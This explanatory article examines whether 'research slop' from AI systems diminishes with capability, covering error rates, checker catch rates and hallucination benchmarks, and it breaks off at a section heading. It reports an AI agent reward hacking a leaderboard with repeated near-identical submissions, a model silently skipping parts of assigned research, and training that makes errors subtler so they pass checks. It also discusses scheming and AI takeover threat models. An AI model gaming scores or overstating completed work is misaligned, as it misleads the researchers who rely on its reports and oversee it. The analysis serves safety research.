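# Whether research slop diminishes as AI models become more capable

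## What research slop is and why its future is disputed

Research slop is research from an AI system that looks sound at first but is wrong, incomplete or overclaimed, without any intent to sabotage. "Slop" is a dismissive word for mass-produced AI text and pictures, much of which is easy to recognise by flaws such as extra fingers and invented facts. Research slop is harder to recognise. Some people who work on AI expect it to disappear as models become more capable. Others expect better models to make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to find.

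One example is a 2025 article by the physicist Steve Hsu in *Physics Letters B*, a peer-reviewed journal. Its main idea came from GPT-5, a model made by OpenAI, and OpenAI executives cited it as evidence that AI can contribute original ideas to physics. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, Hsu has one model propose an idea and a second check it as a precaution, and he warns that even experts can miss the mistakes.

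The paper concerns a possible change to quantum mechanics. In the standard theory, the Hamiltonian, which determines how a system changes over time, does not depend on the system's state. Physicists call theories that drop this rule nonlinear, and such theories may let a signal travel faster than light, which relativity forbids. GPT-5 proposed a test for finding the theories that conflict with relativity. Roughly, a theory fails the test if moving the system forward in time at two distant places gives different results depending on the order of the two steps.

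The test instead detects whether a Hamiltonian is local. Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, compared its results for six Hamiltonians, three linear and three nonlinear. Those built from purely local terms passed and those that couple distant places directly failed, whether or not they were linear. One theory that passed was a nonlinear one that Steven Weinberg proposed in 1989, which Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown to be incompatible with relativity some thirty-five years before Hsu's paper.

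An example with two particles shows why. Suppose that Alice and Bob, far apart, share an entangled pair whose spins always come out opposite, and that Bob's Hamiltonian contains the term λ⟨Z⟩Z. Here Z is the spin of Bob's particle (+1 for up, −1 for down), ⟨Z⟩ is its expected value and λ is a constant. Before anyone measures, up and down are equally likely, so ⟨Z⟩ = 0 and the term vanishes. If Alice measures her particle and finds it up, Bob's is down, so ⟨Z⟩ = −1 and the term becomes −λZ. Alice's measurement has instantly changed Bob's Hamiltonian. GPT-5's test does not account for entanglement, so it does not detect this change.

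Hsu, the journal's reviewers and, at first, Oppenheim all missed the flaw. In the original version of his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Oppenheim complained only that the paper answered an old question in a complicated way, and said he had no reason to think it wrong. He added the more serious charge after a closer reading. Three of the leading models of the day, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reviewed the paper but found the error only after Oppenheim prompted them explicitly. Hsu replied under the blog post that a different nonlinear theory does fail the test, and that the test may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. But that theory couples distant places, so Oppenheim's account predicts that it will fail, and Weinberg's theory remains a counterexample. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri called the central idea neat and said it would have been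 impressive from a graduate student, but accepted that the paper has real problems.

### What counts as slop

Oppenheim's "science slop" also includes work that does nothing to advance understanding. A narrower definition that requires a defect suits the dispute about capability better, because a dull but true result misleads nobody. Even under that definition, slop is closely related to several other concepts.

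A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to an article that does not exist. Slop is a property of a whole piece of work, and work can be slop without containing any invented facts. The calculations in Hsu's paper appear to be correct, but the paper is wrong about how they bear on the question. A bad proof can be slop as a whole and also contain a hallucination, in the form of a false step presented as fact. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, described asking models to solve technical problems and getting back arguments that looked plausible until close analysis showed that one of the steps assumed the conclusion. Demski prefers a colleague's word, "confabulation", partly because models, like people who confabulate, tend to defend what they have made up.

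People make every kind of mistake that models make, and honest human error differs from slop mainly in who the author is. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model and withdrew three of them within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that the other two relied on. Any mathematician might make such an error, and OpenAI corrected the record as a careful author would. The three manuscripts still count as slop because a model wrote them and the error lasted until publication.

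Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the measure instead of doing the intended task. Slop requires neither a score nor an exploit, though reward hacking can lead to it. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes a run in which a small team of agents, all instances of Anthropic's model Claude, had to teach another model sets of artificial concepts, while a leaderboard ranked their submissions by a score on hidden data. The scores climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that the run had gone well. When the group then looked at the agents' answers to questions about their goals, it found that one agent had concluded that the score was mostly noise and had sent in more than ten near-identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky draw. The agent was reward hacking, and anyone who took the best of those scores for progress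 would have slop, in the form of an overclaimed result that looked sound.

Of the AI behaviours that can be hard to distinguish from slop, AI safety researchers most fear scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden goal. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), recounts giving Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project and finding that it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. Yet when Greenblatt asked whether it had completed the full instructions, the model typically answered at once that it had not, which a schemer would have had a reason to hide. Greenblatt attributes the behaviour to a learned tendency to make work look successful, which he calls apparent-success-seeking, rather than to intentional sabotage.

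### Why alignment research is at stake

Slop in an ordinary field is a nuisance, but later work can often correct it. The stakes are higher in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because AI developers plan to give much of this research to AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of the plan. Developers first build agents that can do empirical work, such as writing code and running experiments, and confirm that these agents are not scheming. The agents then help gather evidence that each successive generation is safe. Once they outperform people at every relevant task, they take primary responsibility for the research.

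AI agents already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents worked on correcting ten known faults in models, including deception and flattery of the user. A public benchmark or an automated audit could measure each fault. When it introduced the work, Anthropic wrote that leading developers may eventually let agents automate alignment research. The researchers warned that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

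To explain what makes research tasks hard to supervise, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute place them on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they often do about what a paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down the rule they use.

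A fuzzy task becomes a hard-to-supervise task when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Adding more judges then helps little, because they tend to err in the same direction. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that light supposedly needed to travel, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The institute's researchers think alignment is full of hard-to-supervise tasks and argue that, unlike physics, it could not tolerate such a delay.

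A single paper can mix tasks of different kinds. In Hsu's case the algebra was crisp, and a computer could in principle have checked it line by line, but that check would not have covered whether the test had anything to do with nonlinearity.

### The origin of the dispute

*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, January 2025) argues that slop is the most likely way for AI to lead to disaster. In Wentworth's simplified story, AI systems of roughly human ability arrive first and can speed up research dramatically. Superintelligence comes later, and he expects it to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody has already worked out how to align it. A developer therefore asks the early system for a solution, and it produces slop, which looks fine at first glance. An engineer can test a doubtful bridge design by building a small version and loading it until it breaks, but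 nobody can test an alignment plan on a superintelligence without risking death. The developer believes the problem is solved and carries out the plan, and if anyone ever notices the mistake, it is too late to fix it.

Safer tests exist, such as experiments on weaker models, but *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that a safe proxy may not track what researchers care about.

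Wentworth considered several remedies and thought that each could fail. Asking the AI to attack its own proposal, or to supply evidence that it will work, could fail because arguments that persuade a particular group of researchers are much easier to find than real solutions, so a search is likely to find a persuasive argument first. Probing the AI to establish that it is not scheming would leave open whether its answer is correct. Adding more generations between the early system and superintelligence would not help either, because each generation would have to get sound alignment work out of the next. The argument rests on large assumptions, including that superintelligence is deadly by default and that the developer's alignment team, whose experience is with weaker systems, will not recognise a bad plan.

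Demski replied in February 2025 that the story was plausible. He argued that if slop is the main danger, the interests of safety and capabilities converge, because a less sloppy AI is more useful and the people who rely on it make fewer mistakes. By contrast, safety researchers have tended to label work as either "safety" or "capabilities", and to worry about publishing anything that makes AI more capable. Demski wanted models to be accurate about the limits of their knowledge and to apply knowledge from one context wherever else it is relevant.

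He illustrated the point with a hypothetical method for achieving the second of these aims. If its discoverer keeps the method secret, a future GPT-7 proposes safety measures that are superhumanly convincing but inadequate, and they become the standard. If the discoverer publishes it, GPT-7 assesses its own safety proposals realistically, but AI progress overall speeds up. Demski acknowledged the faster progress as a drawback and was not certain that the benefit justified it. One commenter thought it did not, because the ability to understand complex matters correctly is the main thing still missing for dangerous superintelligence, so fixing slop would hasten the danger as much as the help.

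The same commenter put the first position in the dispute most briefly, saying that an AI that produces slop is more or less an AI that does not work very well. The strongest version of the claim is that superficially appealing nonsense does not accomplish ambitious goals, so a system that accomplishes them must have largely stopped producing it, which would make slop a passing stage. (The commenter was not optimistic about alignment, and thought that weak AI could fail to solve it just as badly by answering "I don't know".) Seth Herd, in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, suggests how that stage might end. People produce slop too, but they have learned to double-check a doubtful step or argue against a conclusion they like. Models do this less often and less well. Developers have an incentive to train such skills because they could also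 make models more efficient.

The opposing position is that models' ability to convince people is improving faster than their accuracy. On this view, training rewards work that evaluators approve of, so the errors they can see become rare while the others survive. A more capable model then leaves fewer mistakes for users to find, but each one is harder to spot. Demski described a developer who tried a tool that builds whole applications from a written request, found it magical on a few simple examples, and lost nearly all enthusiasm over the next few hours. Demski expected the underlying fault to remain in later tools, which would impress people for days and then weeks, until some failures came to light only after months or years.

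A middle position is that the answer depends on how easily the work can be checked. Demski relied on this distinction when a colleague predicted that OpenAI's o3-pro would write proofs with flaws that only a team of mathematicians could find. He answered that he could ask the model for a version that a computer can verify, and count it as a failure if the model didn't produce one. Greenblatt expects faults that are easy to notice and measure to diminish fairly quickly, but thinks it very likely that similar faults will persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and where checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.

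## How often errors occur and how often they are caught

People who expect slop to disappear tend to look at how often models make errors, and people who expect it to persist tend to look at how often anyone notices them, so the two sides often don't address each other's arguments. Someone who relies on the finished research needs to know how much of the work that passes the checks is wrong, which depends on both.

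The error rate, q, is the share of outputs that contain a consequential error. The catch rate, d, is the share of those outputs that a check detects. The check may be a referee, a second model, a set of software tests or several of these in a row. Residual error is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

### From error rate to residual error

Suppose that a model produces 100 pieces of work and that the check never rejects a correct one. Of the 100q wrong pieces, the check stops a fraction d, so 100q(1 − d) get through. All 100(1 − q) correct pieces get through as well. Dividing the wrong pieces that pass by everything that passes, and cancelling the hundreds, gives

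residual error = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)].

If an older model has an error rate of 40% and a check catches 90% of its errors, then of 100 outputs, 40 are wrong and the check stops 36. The other 4 pass along with 60 correct ones, so 4 in 64, or 6.25%, of the accepted outputs are wrong. If a newer model has an error rate of 10% but the check catches only 40% of its errors, 6 wrong outputs pass along with 90 correct ones, and 6 in 96 is again 6.25%. The newer model makes a quarter as many errors, but its accepted work is just as likely to be wrong.

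The reason is easier to see in odds, the ratio of wrong work to right. Checking multiplies these odds by the miss rate, 1 − d. Before checking, the newer model's odds of error are one-sixth of the older model's (10 to 90 instead of 40 to 60), but the miss rate is six times as high (60% instead of 10%), so the two changes cancel. If the check had caught only 20% of the newer model's errors, residual error would have risen to 8.2%.

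Worse checking can undo only so much of an improvement. If a check catches nothing, the residual error equals the error rate. A newer model that errs in fewer than 6.25% of its outputs therefore leaves fewer errors than the older one in this example, however bad the checking becomes. The pessimistic argument holds only if the error rate stays fairly high on the work in question.

Although the two models have equal residual error, the newer one leaves six undetected errors per 100 attempts and the older one leaves four, because more of the newer model's work passes. If a laboratory switched to the newer model and made 1,000 attempts instead of 100, the number of undetected errors would rise from 4 to 60.

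Real checks also reject some correct work. If a check wrongly rejects a share f of the correct outputs, the term (1 − q) in the formula becomes (1 − q)(1 − f), and residual error rises because fewer correct outputs remain. Such false rejections are common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the automatic graders that developers use in training, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, most often because the grader mishandled language, formatting or notation. With f at 50%, residual error in both halves of the example would be 11.8% instead of 6.25%. The two models would still have the same residual error, provided that the check wrongly rejects the same share of each model's correct outputs.

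False alarms can also lower the catch rate if they teach people to ignore warnings, including correct ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test on unaltered papers in which a panel judged 30% of the AI reviewers' mathematical objections to astrophysics papers to be clearly false, and 67% of those to machine-learning papers. The figure for general objections was 3%.

### Why errors may get harder to catch

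A catch rate can fall as far as it did in the break-even example, from 90% to 40%, without anything having gone wrong with the checks. Suppose the checks catch 95% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, and no output contains more than one error. Per 100 outputs, an older model makes 20 obvious errors and 5 subtle ones. On average, the checks catch 19 of the obvious errors and 1.5 of the subtle ones, so the catch rate is 82% and 4.5 errors go undetected.

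A newer model makes 1 obvious error and 4 subtle ones. The checks catch 2.15 of these 5 errors on average, a catch rate of 43%. The other 2.85 go undetected, and residual error falls from 5.7% to 2.9%. The checks are as good as before, and the newer model makes fewer errors of both kinds. The catch rate has fallen only because most of the obvious errors, which are easy to catch, are gone. People who see only the undetected errors may still think errors are becoming subtler, since the subtle share of those has risen from 78% to 98%.

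The disappearance of easy errors could raise the number of undetected errors only indirectly, if people who rarely find anything wrong start checking less carefully.

People give better models harder tasks, on which the models may make more subtle errors than their predecessors made on simpler work. If the newer model makes 5 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones per 100 outputs on these tasks, 7.25 go undetected, compared with 4.5 for the older model. Checks may also catch a smaller share of errors on harder tasks, which would raise the newer model's figure further.

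Training against the checker, which rewards a model for work that passes a particular check, can raise the number of undetected errors even when the tasks stay the same. The training may remove an error or replace it with one that the check misses. In the example, an obvious error has a 5% chance of going undetected and a subtle one has a 70% chance. Removing an obvious error therefore prevents 0.05 undetected errors on average, while making it subtle adds 0.65, which cancels the benefit of thirteen removals. If training removes 15 of the older model's 20 obvious errors and makes the other 5 subtle, the error rate falls from 25% to 10%, but the number of undetected errors rises from 4.5 to 7.

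In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how the catch rate depends on the model that produced the work. They had 15 language models solve problems with known answers, and then had each model judge solutions by all 15 without seeing the correct answers. To keep difficulty equal, they calculated catch rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

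The weaker models' wrong solutions more often contained contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes or no final answer. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Harder tasks cannot explain the drop in the catch rate, because all the models attempted the same problems. Much of the drop probably occurred because a smaller share of the stronger models' errors were easy to catch. The experiment cannot rule out an effect of training against checkers, because the models differed in training as well as in strength.

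A drop from 68% to 17% raises the miss rate from 32% to 83%, or about 2.6 times. The stronger model then leaves less residual error only if its odds of error are more than 2.6 times lower. If the weaker model errs half the time, for example, the stronger one has to err less than about 28% of the time. (This assumes that the same catch rates hold on all problems, including those that some of the models always solved.)

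In another part of the study, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter the answers of two models in Google's Gemma 2 family. On a set of 181 mathematical problems, the larger model was right 10.3 percentage points more often than the smaller one. Among the answers that passed the filter, its lead was only 2.5 points. All of these models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the experiment is better evidence that filtering narrows the gap between models than of how much it does so now.

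### Fixed tasks and frontier tasks

Whether models seem to be improving also depends on the tasks they are tested on. A fixed-task comparison gives successive models the same tasks, while a frontier-task comparison gives each model tasks near the limit of its ability, so difficulty rises with capability.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the AI evaluation organisation METR estimates how long each of its tasks, most of them in software, takes a human expert, then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, so every model, however capable, has a predicted failure rate of 50% at its own horizon.

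Suppose, for simplicity, that the odds of failure equal the length of the task divided by the model's time horizon, which is one hour for an older model and 16 hours for a newer one. Suppose also that each failure reaches the checker as finished work, and that the checker catches 80% of errors in one-hour tasks but only 40% in 16-hour tasks, because long work is harder to review.

| Model and task | Error rate | Catch rate | Residual error |
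|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, one-hour tasks | 50% | 80% | 16.7% |
| Newer model, one-hour tasks | 5.9% | 80% | 1.2% |
| Newer model, 16-hour tasks | 50% | 40% | 37.5% |

Between the two models, the error rate on the fixed tasks falls to less than an eighth of what it was, and residual error almost vanishes. On tasks at each model's own frontier, the error rate does not change, and residual error more than doubles. Users can expect the first result if they keep asking for the same things, and the second if they use the whole improvement to attempt harder tasks. Research leans towards the second, since a problem that last year's model solved reliably is no longer much of a research problem.

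It is also hard to keep comparing models on the same tasks, because models become too capable for the tests to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. METR (2026) increased its number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger set.

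Even on fixed tasks, the errors that remain may change in character as models improve. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Qwen3 models of different sizes the same general-knowledge questions. The larger models did better on both easy and hard questions. When they got easy questions wrong, they were more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to vary more between attempts, though that trend was noisy. Asking a model the same question again and looking for disagreement can therefore expose an answer that keeps changing, but it misses an error that the model repeats every time.

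### Severity

The formula counts all consequential errors equally, even though an undetected wrong reference may waste only ten minutes of a reader's time and an undetected flaw in a central argument may set a field back by years. For example, one model might leave ten undetected errors per 100 outputs, each of which takes an hour to correct later, while another leaves only one, which takes 200 hours. The second model would have a tenth as many undetected errors but require twenty times as much correction time.

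One remedy is to sort errors into classes, multiply the number of undetected errors in each class by the typical harm per error, and add up the results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply a similar calculation from safety engineering to AI agents. They multiply the probability that an agent breaks a constraint, such as a ban on deleting data, by the average severity of its violations. But they leave the result out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look good on average.

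The error rate can also vary greatly depending on which mistakes count as consequential. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, but it flagged mistakes that might affect the results or mislead a reader in only 24% to 36%, depending on the venue. The checker and human experts also differed on severity. Of 263 mistakes that the experts confirmed, the experts marked 86 as substantive and the checker marked 76, but only 62 mistakes were on both lists.

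Corrections in medicine also vary in severity. According to *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial*, only 6 of the 38 errors in one set of corrections to clinical-trial articles were serious enough to affect a study's conclusions. A falling error count is therefore weak evidence of progress unless it comes with a breakdown by severity.

### Measuring errors that nobody has found

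Measuring a model's error rate requires a random sample of its outputs, taken before any filtering, and a way to tell which are wrong. An answer key or software tests are enough for many well-defined tasks, though the measured rate still depends on the standard used to judge the outputs. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work holistically rather than algorithmically.

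Measuring residual error requires a sample of accepted outputs and a second check that is better than the first. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave a Google DeepMind agent 700 problems that a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures listed as open. The agent's own verifier passed 212 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians could reach a definite verdict on 200 of these, and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a misreading of the problem, which left 13 that were correct in the intended sense. Residual error was therefore 68.5%, or 93.5% if answers to misread problems also count as errors.

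The verifier may still have been fairly good. If all 488 responses it did not pass were wrong, it caught 488 of at least 625 flawed responses, or about 78%. The true rate may be lower, because the mathematicians graded only the responses it passed and some of the 488 may have been correct. The error rate among passed responses was high mainly because the problems were so hard that nearly nine in ten responses were flawed.

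The catch rate is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on how many errors the check missed, and that number is unknown when nobody has the true answer. A reviewer who finds four mistakes in a paper may have found all of them or only a tenth.

Researchers can estimate how many errors a check misses by planting some on purpose, a technique software engineers were already using in the 1970s. If the check finds 60% of the planted errors, they assume it also finds 60% of the natural ones. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and their checker found 60% of them. It had flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per published paper, and experts confirmed 83.2% of the flags they examined, which suggests about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. Dividing by 60% to include the mistakes the checker missed gives an estimate of 6.5. In one experiment described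 in *Keep calm and carry on*, human reviewers found an average of about three of nine major planted errors.

The weak point of tests that use planted errors is the assumption that these are as hard to find as natural ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, had to discard a first set of planted errors because AI models found them too easily. *FLAWS* (2025), a similar benchmark, kept only 7% of the errors written by GPT-5 after filtering out invalid and easy ones. The catch rate on such a test depends heavily on how strict the filters are. Some planted errors are also not real errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) examined 40 of its planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not to be errors.

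Another approach is to wait for later work to refute the mistakes, but this is slow and misses many of them. Margalida and Colomer (2016), in *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality*, found that corrections took an average of 136 days to appear in *Science* and 233 days in *Nature*. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* points out that negative studies that overturn a positive finding often go unpublished, and that nobody has had time to replicate recent papers. Comparing AI models by how often later work refutes their results would therefore favor the newest model, because people have had the least time to examine its work.

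A quicker method is to have two checkers work separately and use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second checker found half of the first one's errors, so those 15 are presumably half of all the errors, which makes 30 in total. Together the checkers found 25, so both missed about 5.

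This works only if the checkers miss different errors. If they tend to miss the same ones, the overlap in what they catch is large and the estimate of remaining errors is too low. A claim can also pass a check and still be false. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a method for doing economic theory with AI agents, warns that a flawed lemma would pass undetected if the model that proposed it and the model that checked it shared the flaw.

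In Litvak's experiment, the best AI system found 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Without the list of planted errors, the results would not have revealed that these seven existed. They fall in what might be called the evaluator gap, the difference between the errors a piece of work can contain and the errors the available checkers can find. Litvak considered estimating the true number of errors of each type by dividing the number found by the catch rate for that type, but this doesn't work for a type that no system ever catches, because its catch rate is zero.

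## Factual errors and invented sources across model generations

Factual questions are the easiest place to compare errors across model generations, because graders already know the answers and can check every response. A response can be right, wrong, or an abstention, in which the model declines to answer because it does not know. A model that learns to abstain makes fewer errors without learning any new facts.

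### Why models hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season. The paper, written mostly by OpenAI researchers, traces such answers to both main stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true. They compare writing with a simpler job, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Imagine a pile in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile: it labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number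 of possible errors. A well-calibrated model that rarely wrote errors would therefore sort well, so wherever sorting is hopeless, such a model must write errors. In symbols,

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, m is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of the training text that those statements make up. Pretraining drives δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities.

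For a person whose birthday the text never mentions, one date is right and 364 are wrong. The best the model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. It misclassifies all the true statements and none of the errors, so m is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the error rate of a model that picks a date at random.

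Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it has had no chance to memorise by using an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how much is missing from the sample. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after pretraining.

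Other errors come from weaknesses in the model. When the researchers asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spells the word out and reliably counts one. Better models can avoid mistakes of this kind, but reasoning can't supply a birthday that was missing from the training data. A search engine might, and models that can search do hallucinate less, but they must still either guess or abstain when the search finds nothing.

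None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to anything they couldn't answer. Post-training, the second stage of training, could teach a language model to behave more like that. Kalai and colleagues blame post-training's limited success on the usual tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average and an abstention scores nothing, so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when unsure.

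Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the examiner wants the model to have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2). A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6 and should abstain. In ordinary grading, t = 0, so any guess is worth making.

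The rule helps only if a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less well calibrated after later training. The paper proves that ordinary grading rewards guessing, but it does not measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from that grading.

### Fewer errors through abstention

Two small OpenAI models illustrate the effect of abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same research, gives their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the newer model slightly lower, although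 it made about a third as many errors.

The newer model showed no gain in knowledge over o4-mini. Its error rate was 49 percentage points lower because it abstained more often. Its abstention rate was 51 points higher, and its rate of correct answers was 2 points lower. When it did answer, it was wrong 54% of the time, compared with 76% for o4-mini. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4. A program that abstained on every question would score zero, which is higher than both.

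*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, applies the same idea to 6,000 harder questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than abstentions or partial answers. This rate is easy to misread because it leaves out how often a model lacks the right answer. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is the rate multiplied by the number of those questions that the model did not get right.

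In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate covers only the 43% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the test first appeared, in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both figures), and the rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead, but mainly through greater accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and only four of 40 models had a net score above zero. Another model in the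 same family had a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*.

One generation later, the ranking of Google's models had reversed. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measured a hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon also had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. No GPT model was in the top three on any of these measures.

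Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 answered about 68 correctly and 22 incorrectly, based on its published accuracy of 68% and net score of 46. Carbon answered about 59 correctly and about 5 incorrectly, based on its published net score and hallucination rate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (November 2026) | 68 | 22 | 10 |
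| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 59 | 5 | 36 |

Carbon answered about as many questions correctly as GPT-5.5 and made roughly an eighth as many errors. Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time instead of declining to answer. Fable would suit a user who wants as many correct answers as possible and can check them, but Carbon would be better for someone who has to take the answers on trust. Argon made even fewer errors, at most about four per 100 questions, but it missed the top three for net score, so it can have answered no more than about half of the questions correctly.

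The comparison over time is a little rough because version 1.1 of the test dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the original, so they have probably improved more since 2025 than the net scores indicate. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions, so a developer could train a model on the answers. There is no sign that this has happened on any scale. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

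A low hallucination rate does not require a capable model, however. In June 2026 the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. OpenAI illustrates how this can happen with a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline to answer, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Capability determines how many questions a model can answer correctly, but whether it guesses at the rest depends heavily on how its developer trained it. This is probably why the rates of Google's models could fall so far in a single generation.

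Two other tests suggest that models' habit of abstaining is fragile. HalluHard tests models in conversations of several turns, and frontier models still hallucinated at high rates on it in mid-2026. AbstentionBench consists of questions that a model should decline, for instance because they lack essential information or rest on a false premise. Training models to reason, the kind of training that lets them count the Ds in a word, made them worse at abstaining on this benchmark.

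### Old faults in new models

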